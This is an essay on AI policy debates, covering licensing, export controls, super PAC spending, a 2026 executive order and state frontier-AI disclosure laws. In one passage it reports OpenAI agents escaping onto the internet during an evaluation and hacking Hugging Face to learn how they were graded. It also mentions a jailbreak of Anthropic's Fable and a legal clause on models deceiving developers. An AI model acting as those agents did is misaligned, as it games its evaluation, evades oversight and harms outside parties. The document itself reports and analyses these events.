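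The case for racing depends on the assumption that leadership in AI brings economic and military power. The R Street Institute made this argument in 2023, when it tied AI to America's competitive advantage and geopolitical strength. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, a country that is a few months ahead in building models gains less than one that is better at using them. This objection is strong for the economy but weaker for military uses. It is weaker still for cyberattacks because attackers don't have to wait for diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

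Race accelerationists also assume that China would not slow down if the United States did. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues more generally that no major power will give up AI capabilities while its adversaries are developing theirs. In an essay reported on in Axios' *First look* (2026), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead call for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by both countries. Under their proposal, companies would disclose everything except the trained parameters of their models, so that outsiders could check their work.

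A skeptic would say verification is the hard part, since a government could hide a research program. The R Street paper allows that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, much as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons, but expects trade-offs. Kokotajlo and his colleagues know that governments may ignore them. So the race argument may be right about what China would do alone, but that doesn't prove an agreement is impossible.

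The last assumption is that regulation slows American companies enough to affect the race. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at R Street, told a House subcommittee that a patchwork of state laws would amount to America shooting itself in the foot. Thierer (2025) supports this by comparing the United States with Europe, where he thinks heavy regulation devastated the digital economy. Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. Some rules may even help a country stay ahead. For example, a security rule could make its laboratories protect their models from theft.

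For that reason, the race argument does not reliably support less government. It can justify subsidies, export controls and close cooperation between AI companies and intelligence agencies. Export controls are a form of nonproliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose. Thierer himself argues that federal officials should oversee the most advanced models, partly because they have classified intelligence that state officials lack.

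### Permissionless innovation

Thierer made his main argument before the AI race began. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that the creators of a new technology should generally be free to develop and deploy it without officials' approval, unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. He rejects precaution, which he says demands proof that an invention will do no harm at all.

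Thierer's argument does not depend on a belief in superintelligence. His examples in 2014 were taxi apps, home rentals, genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and household devices connected to the internet. The argument also does not treat speed as a goal. Thierer would not object if people who were free to build something chose to take their time, but an accelerationist would.

In a talk published by the Technology Liberation Front (2017), a technology policy blog, Thierer divided his position into five claims. Some are much easier to defend than others, so they deserve separate treatment.

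Thierer holds that innovation matters more to long-term human well-being than anything else, which is close to Andreessen's belief about growth. Thierer's favorite example is the internet. Until 1989 the law barred commercial use of it, and a 1982 handbook warned students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sending commercial email over its predecessor was illegal. Few people at the time could see what they were missing. The example shows that restrictions can do large, hidden harm, but one success can't show how often lifting restrictions fails. Thierer could reply that he proposes allowing innovation as a default, with exceptions, and that a default only has to be right most of the time.

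Thierer thinks people usually adapt to new technologies by trial and error, developing new habits and norms as they go, and that they can't do so if the law stops them from trying the technology. But people can learn from an error only if they survive it. His exception for serious harm is supposed to cover such cases, but the evidence needed to invoke it may be in the developer's own test results, which outsiders can't see. In 2025 he suggested that Congress might consider new transparency requirements, which would partly solve this problem.

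**Restrictions should be a last resort.** In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer compares the choice to a traffic light, with precaution near red and permissionless innovation near green. R Street likewise wants the law to treat AI innovation as innocent until proven guilty. The comparison with criminal law is imperfect, because courts presume people innocent to protect them from unjust punishment, and requiring a company to test its product before selling it is not a punishment. Thierer would probably answer that the delay harms everyone who has to wait for the product.

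**Policy should respond to evidence of concrete harm, not to worst-case scenarios.** *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why this is difficult. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to regulate it well, and by the time they do, people have built businesses and habits around it that are hard to change. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that experts often recognize exponential trends too late. The International Energy Agency, for instance, spent more than a decade predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

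The best reply is an economic argument for waiting. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing law while gathering evidence. Waiting has option value because a government that has not yet acted can still choose among policies once it knows more, but it may be unable to undo the damage from a bad rule. This is a good argument when the harms of waiting are reversible, but otherwise the same reasoning favors acting early, because a serious accident also takes away options. Both sides therefore need to specify which harms they mean.

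Deregulators argue that flexible remedies after harm are better than controls before it. This claim most clearly separates them from people who want no rules. The International Center for Law & Economics would apply existing law on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the same liability whether a human or a machine causes the harm. A company could not escape liability by blaming its AI, but using AI would not increase its risk of being sued. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security already cover AI.

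Such a remedy works only if victims find out that AI harmed them and can prove it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that the tool existed. Defenders of existing law can answer that victims of human discrimination face the same problem, and that a special rule for machines would only push employers back to biased managers.

Other deregulators emphasize different values. Inserra (2024), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts speech first in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* because people use AI to create images and compose arguments. His objection would apply even if AI never improved again. Londono, also at Cato, writes that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules until people understand the technology's benefits, not doing nothing. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its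 Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a primer that documents extreme rhetoric about AI and calls the public reaction a "technopanic". This is a fair warning about how people come to support bad laws, but frightened people can still be right about a danger.

Thierer's testimony also describes a fairly detailed role for government. He wants Congress to override state rules on advanced models and put the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of the safety of these models, with more authority and funding if needed. He accepts that some agencies may need more technical training and is open to "tailored liability rules". He would stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias but still let them punish harmful uses under general law. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with some of this. A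 follower of e/acc would have trouble justifying a federal agency's oversight of the most advanced models.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future

The policies a16z lobbies for are closer to Thierer's program than to Andreessen's manifesto. Thierer's testimony cites the firm's papers on the constitutional limits of state AI laws, the division of work between Congress and the states, and the burden of regulation on small companies. The firm's founders also fund Leading the Future, the largest political network on this side of the debate, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

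Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology companies' political spending, the network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. A third, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

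The tracker shows $80.8 million raised. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Other totals are higher because they include more organizations. The committee told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

Zac Moffatt, a strategist for the network, told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim more bluntly as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Both descriptions can be true, since a national framework could be strict or weak, or might never be enacted.

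By the tracker's count, the network spent $37.3 million on 50 races in the 2026 elections:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 |

Leading the Future spent all of its money against Democrats in one primary, for a Manhattan congressional seat. Its target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First, a rival network with substantial support from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost in June, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated Bores without getting a friendlier candidate, though other politicians may still have learned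 that writing an AI law can attract well-funded opposition.

The network had also claimed early victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, but such claims can mislead. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake inflated its success rate by backing candidates who were sure to win. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election spending into safe seats.

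Its largest expense in a competitive November race was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning.

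These results don't show whether voters support permissionless innovation. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. The public was most clearly angry about data centers, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. This opposition is a serious problem for accelerationists, who need many data centers, but it matters less to someone whose main concern is that programmers should not need a license.

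Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, shortly before the election, that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

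## Why both reject pauses and licensing

Accelerationists would oppose a bill to license frontier AI models, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor, but mostly for different reasons. Accelerationists object that asking for permission takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor object that licensing would not stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and would leave society more exposed once they spread. Both sides also distrust the officials who would issue the licenses.

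### The case against nonproliferation

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if AI were about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence, licensing and other nonproliferation policies would be appealing, and possibly necessary, because a government can monitor a handful of developers. They reject these policies because they do not expect this to happen.

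They doubt that any government could enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge is already widespread, and a wealthy state can easily afford the computing power. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Criminals would ignore a licensing rule, and inspectors watching large data centers would miss models trained in small ones. A government would need increasingly harsh measures to keep enforcing the restrictions.

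This argument is about the cost of matching a given model, which falls every year, but the cost of building the best model need not fall too. A license aimed at the best models could therefore delay each new capability, even if it couldn't block any of them permanently. In their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Even a few months may be useful, and they accept that government testing before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. Part of their disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore about how much such a delay would help and what drawbacks it would have.

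They also think that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, as worms in the 2000s spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. A policy of limiting powerful models to a few organizations fails all at once if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research requires.

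Having more companies with dangerous models also carries a risk, because each one is another place a model could be stolen from. It is also unclear how much a license would add to concentration. The cost of training already keeps most companies out, so a license increases concentration only if it excludes companies that could otherwise have competed, for example because they can't afford the lawyers and auditors.

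Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty, arguing that the state should not restrict people for reasons they can reasonably reject. Of their objections, this is the one new evidence is most likely to weaken. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think that AI agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that this calls for urgent action.

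That belief is much harder to reject than a belief in superintelligence. A license justified only by the danger of cyberattacks would probably withstand the liberty objection better than SB 1047 did, but the objections about enforcement and single points of failure would still apply. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan have not moved toward licensing. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in methods of controlling agents. They also propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase for moderating AI development.

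### What a delay would cost

Narayanan and Kapoor can make little use of Andreessen's argument that delaying AI leads to deaths. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects, which they think depend on deployment. On that view, a six-month pause in training would postpone few benefits and prevent few harms.

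Requiring a license to release models can keep a finished tool from people who are ready to use it. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026, OpenAI accepted limits on a new model at the government's request but complained that this kind of process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. An accelerationist can fairly count that as a harm caused by delay, and so can anyone who wants defenders to have good AI.

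The race with China is a better argument against a pause than against a license. A pause stops a company from building its next model, but under licensing a company can keep building one model while officials test another. Opponents still used the argument against a voluntary review. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection to a draft executive order on government access to models before release was that it would slow American developers.

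The race argument doesn't depend on whether AI is normal, so someone can reject nearly everything in the normal-technology view and still oppose a pause. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is abnormally powerful and adversaries are getting better at attacking, the West cannot safely slow down its own defenses.

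The two sides agree most about how far officials can be trusted. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. These might serve the public at first and later restrict speech, as in China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what information those products may provide. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear concentrated authority, but they favor having several regulators rather than none.

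The argument that licensing gives officials too much power over developers is stronger for some kinds of license than others. Officials with full discretion can demand nearly anything before granting a license. They have much less room to do so if a statute sets out what a developer must show and lets a court review a refusal. But hearings and appeals take time, so an accelerationist may have to choose between these protections and a faster decision.

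### A license that slows nobody down

Suppose Congress required a license to build frontier models and gave it to only three companies. Officials approve every model the day it is submitted, and the three companies together advance exactly as fast as the whole industry would have without licensing. Everyone else has to build on their models or stay behind the frontier. We can only infer each side's view of this arrangement from its stated premises.

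Under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, a licensing system that left only three models in use would still be a mistake. A flaw in one model could affect a third of the economy's AI applications, and outside researchers would depend on the models' developers for access. The excluded companies would lose the freedom to compete, and the license still wouldn't stop a foreign government or a criminal group from training a model.

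Someone who cares only about speed would not object. Some people who want to beat China might even prefer three national champions, since the government could protect three laboratories from spies more easily than 30. Jezos and bayeslord, who wrote the e/acc notes, would presumably call the example impossible, because they think less variety among companies means slower improvement. They may be right, but they would be disputing the assumption about speed. If that assumption held, their remaining objection would have to be that they distrust the officials who picked the winners.

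Principled deregulators would still object to making people get permission to build something. Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, worries in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that even a voluntary review could favor incumbents. The thought experiment therefore distinguishes Narayanan and Kapoor from people who value speed, but not from people who value permissionless innovation.

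Narayanan and Kapoor would also disagree with deregulators about market concentration that arose without licensing. If three companies came to dominate the market without government help, the danger from shared flaws would be the same as under licensing, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want the government to promote competition. A deregulator could still appeal to existing antitrust law, but would have no general objection to the outcome, since nobody had needed the government's permission.

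### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI he had seen, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He described the fear of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark thinks has a 60% chance of happening by 2028. Thompson thinks most disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he considers it abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He wrote that if AI is abnormal, he could see why the government would need "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore took him to be implying support for such regulations.

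Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did so in their Knight Institute reply. They describe a spectrum, with three marks that make an intervention more extraordinary:

- *Precaution.* The government restricts an activity because of harm it anticipates, not harm that anyone has demonstrated. This is worse if a less restrictive alternative, such as investing in resilience, would work.
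- *Burden on people not responsible for the harm.* A limit on what AI companies may release falls on toolmakers and their customers, when the harm comes from criminals who misuse the tool.
- *Bypassing normal process.* Officials act through emergency declarations or executive orders, and so avoid the procedures that make restrictions on liberty democratically accountable.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the better the justification it needs.

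They also argue that such interventions demand a great deal even when they work. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was possible only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so governments trying to control it would extend their restrictions from closed models to open-weight ones, and perhaps eventually to the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to specify where they would stop.

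Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples weaken the claim that controls tend to escalate, because in both cases the government went too far and then retreated. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled the restrictions back. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Congress passed a much narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

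They also note that terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance, which Americans accepted. So history doesn't settle whether powers over AI would grow or shrink. That probably depends on who has an interest in keeping or ending them. Encryption, for example, had the support of banks and online shops.

The definition's criterion about responsibility fits misuse well, since a criminal who writes malicious software with a chatbot is more to blame than the company that made the chatbot. But it fits poorly when an AI company's own agents break into someone else's computers during a test. The developer is then responsible, so restricting the developer puts the burden in the right place. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their September essay when they call for liability.

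### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Kapoor and Narayanan, who treat AI as normal, call these controls a "modest" intervention because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to keep their lead in innovation. They think reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Thompson, by contrast, wrote that he could understand a plan that combined treating AI as normal with letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

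Kapoor and Narayanan now find chip controls tolerable as a way to stay ahead of a rival, although their 2025 essay lists export controls on hardware as an example of nonproliferation, which it urges policymakers to reject. The two positions are compatible if the controls are judged by their purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan think the controls work badly as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because anyone can download an open-weight model or use a leading company's model over the internet without owning special chips.

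Calling chip controls "modest" also understates how many of the three marks they have. They are precautionary, and they burden a seller and many buyers who have done nothing wrong. Congress gave the executive branch the power to control exports, but officials have wide discretion in using it. The controls seem modest because governments have long restricted exports, but precedent is not one of the marks. A better defense might be that a ban on selling hardware abroad leaves Americans free to build, study and publish models.

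Chips are also AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far better on physical goods than on software and data. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can slow a rival's training. It is more convincing when applied to using models, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

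Accelerationists disagree about restricting chip exports because they have different aims. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, denying it chips should help. If the aim is to make other countries depend on American technology, bans are counterproductive because they give foreign chipmakers a protected market. Someone who wants intelligence to grow for the sake of civilization has little reason to limit anyone's computing power.

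### Federal control of model releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began work on an executive order that included a voluntary review of AI models. The White House invited technology executives to a signing in May but canceled it hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders stopped the signing. Some critics feared that the voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

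The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

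Much of the rest fits the normal-technology program. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and it calls for better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it provides no new money, and officials were only to find out whether existing grant programs had funds to spare.

In May, when the order was still a rumor, Kapoor and Narayanan placed it relatively low on their scale. The published text mostly supports that placement. The review is precautionary, but it burdens developers only lightly as long as they can really decline it. The order does worse on process, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes it as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking.

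On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models late that night. It did so for every customer because it could not check nationality on that scale.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially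 stop new releases.

Ambient Advantage Briefing's *Fable 5 Killed by US Export Order, OpenAI Files for IPO* (2026) relays Sacks's side of the story, which is that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. If so, Anthropic had some warning. But without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was serious.

The directive has all three marks of an extraordinary intervention, though the third, responsibility, is open to some doubt. It anticipated a harm that no one had publicly demonstrated, and it reached Anthropic as a letter, without a hearing or published criteria. It also took the models away from customers who had not misused them. Anthropic is a less clear case because it designed the safeguards, much as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes.

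The episode also shows that a government can easily control a model that a domestic company runs on its own computers, since one letter removed two models in an evening. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government had much less control over the underlying capability. Open-weight models are even harder to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on them, but only at the right chokepoints.

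Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks. He announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So a license requirement was in effect, at least for foreign users, ten days after an order that disclaimed one.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. This was closer to licensing than the Fable case, because the permission came before the general release.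 No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether developers could share their models with foreign governments. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework.

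"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to tell whether it describes a lasting system, because there have been only two cases, one cleared release and one withdrawal, and the rules are secret. The secrecy makes it worse for developers than an ordinary license, since they can't know what they have to do to qualify.

A White House adviser said in 2026 that there would be "no FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, so an equivalent for AI would be a form of licensing, and Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose it. But Congress gave the FDA its powers, companies know roughly what evidence it requires, and they can challenge its decisions in court. The process for an FDA for AI would therefore have been less unusual than the one the administration used that June.

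| Intervention | Precautionary | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access under the June order | Yes | Slightly, if companies can decline | Partly |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Customers yes, Anthropic arguably | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| An "FDA for AI" created by Congress | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for a model's own failures | No |

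Opponents of licensing split over these events. Stout praised the order for addressing national security without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued instead that the order had created an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements even the administration did not seem to know. Sacks had reportedly helped to derail a voluntary review in May, yet in June he defended a compulsory withdrawal. Trusting the officials in charge would reconcile the two positions, but it would also mean that distrust of officials was never the real objection.

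PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach now longed for regulation like President Biden's. Axios' *AI+ Government* used the term "shadow AI policy" for case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A strict rule is easier to plan around than an unpredictable official, so a company that wants to move quickly may have good reason to prefer the rule.

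Other critics wanted a proper law. Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported a similar view, that the government should have this power but had created the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It also reported a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of AI. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These limits partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where such powers would stop.

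Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably prefer a statutory licensing power to a secret one, but it would still be nonproliferation, and their objections about enforcement and single points of failure apply even when officials act lawfully. Their May essay had cited the administration's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" as a worrying example of government control. They had also predicted that policymakers who failed to invest in resilience would be forced into extraordinary measures that were more onerous and less effective. The Commerce Department's letter came the following month, too soon for any new investment to have made a difference.

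## Rules for concrete harms

Deregulators accept that AI can hurt people, but they think existing law already covers most of those harms. In his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer said that every state has a "diverse policy toolkit" of general laws for any real-world harm that AI applications might cause. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, a post for the Cato Institute, wants lawmakers to look at existing rules before writing new ones, and then to address only specific concerns about specific applications. This leaves some room for new rules, but their proponents have to show that existing ones fail.

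Narayanan and Kapoor set a lower bar for regulation, writing in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that when new, highly consequential uses of AI arise, "we can and must regulate them". They also think governments lack the information to know whether existing law is working. Hardly anyone has studied how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want some rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence.

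This argument should trouble deregulators who favor "strategic forbearance", because much of the evidence they would wait for belongs to companies that have no duty to share it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would require

Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific list of policies is in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. They wrote it with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who produced the first draft, and with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The two groups disagree about the long run but found they wanted many of the same policies.

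The essay words only one of its disclosure measures as a legal duty, saying that developers of frontier AI "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures. It says only that the others "should" happen. Independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems during and at the end of training. Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent researchers should have safe harbors, which are guarantees against legal action for people who meet certain conditions. Developers should release detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe. The section heading uses even weaker wording, describing transparency, auditing and reporting as "beneficial".

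Several people with different views had to approve the text, so it would be a mistake to read too much into its wording. A company can hire an auditor voluntarily, but researchers can't grant themselves immunity from lawsuits, so a safe harbor needs either a law or a binding promise from the company. In a talk hosted by the Internet Archive, Kapoor explained that he and other researchers who test AI systems work under the threat that companies will accuse them of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

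In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called for mandatory reports of adverse events. By May 2026, they seem to have wanted mandatory audits too. In an essay that month for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote of "requirements for transparency, auditing, and safe harbors".

The strictest rule in *Common Ground*, which all its authors support, is that current AI systems should not be allowed to control critical systems autonomously. The examples include nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies and government decisions. The paper doesn't say who would enforce this rule. Most deregulators would probably agree about nuclear weapons. But they would have good reason to object to a law that stopped a company from letting AI run its business, because it would restrict private conduct before any harm had occurred.

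### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states now require some of the transparency that *Common Ground* recommends. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. All of them must publish basic information about a new model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property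 damage, in a single incident.

The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
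| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figure for California's fine comes from an analysis by the California Legislature, New York's from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and Illinois's from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives the Illinois reporting deadline and reports that the state senate passed the bill 52 to 5.

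None of these rules amounts to licensing as long as New York cannot refuse to register a developer. SB 53 also leaves out the part of SB 1047 closest to licensing, the ban on releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk. In California, a developer can release a model even after publishing an alarming assessment of it, although it might be sued.

The laws are weaker than they look. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer writes the framework and so has a reason to promise little. The state's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers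 to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's "adverse event reporting" sounds much broader than this.

The public will also see little of what developers report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's reports are exempt too. *Common Ground* calls for information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly, but under these laws it goes to state officials. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit.

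Illinois's approach to audits comes closest to the one in *Common Ground*. But Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois audit as a check on compliance, while *Common Ground* calls for auditors to evaluate the safety of the systems themselves. A company with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance audit and still fail a safety audit.

It is fairly safe to infer that Narayanan and Kapoor support these three laws, since they support transparency requirements in general and call better transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk.

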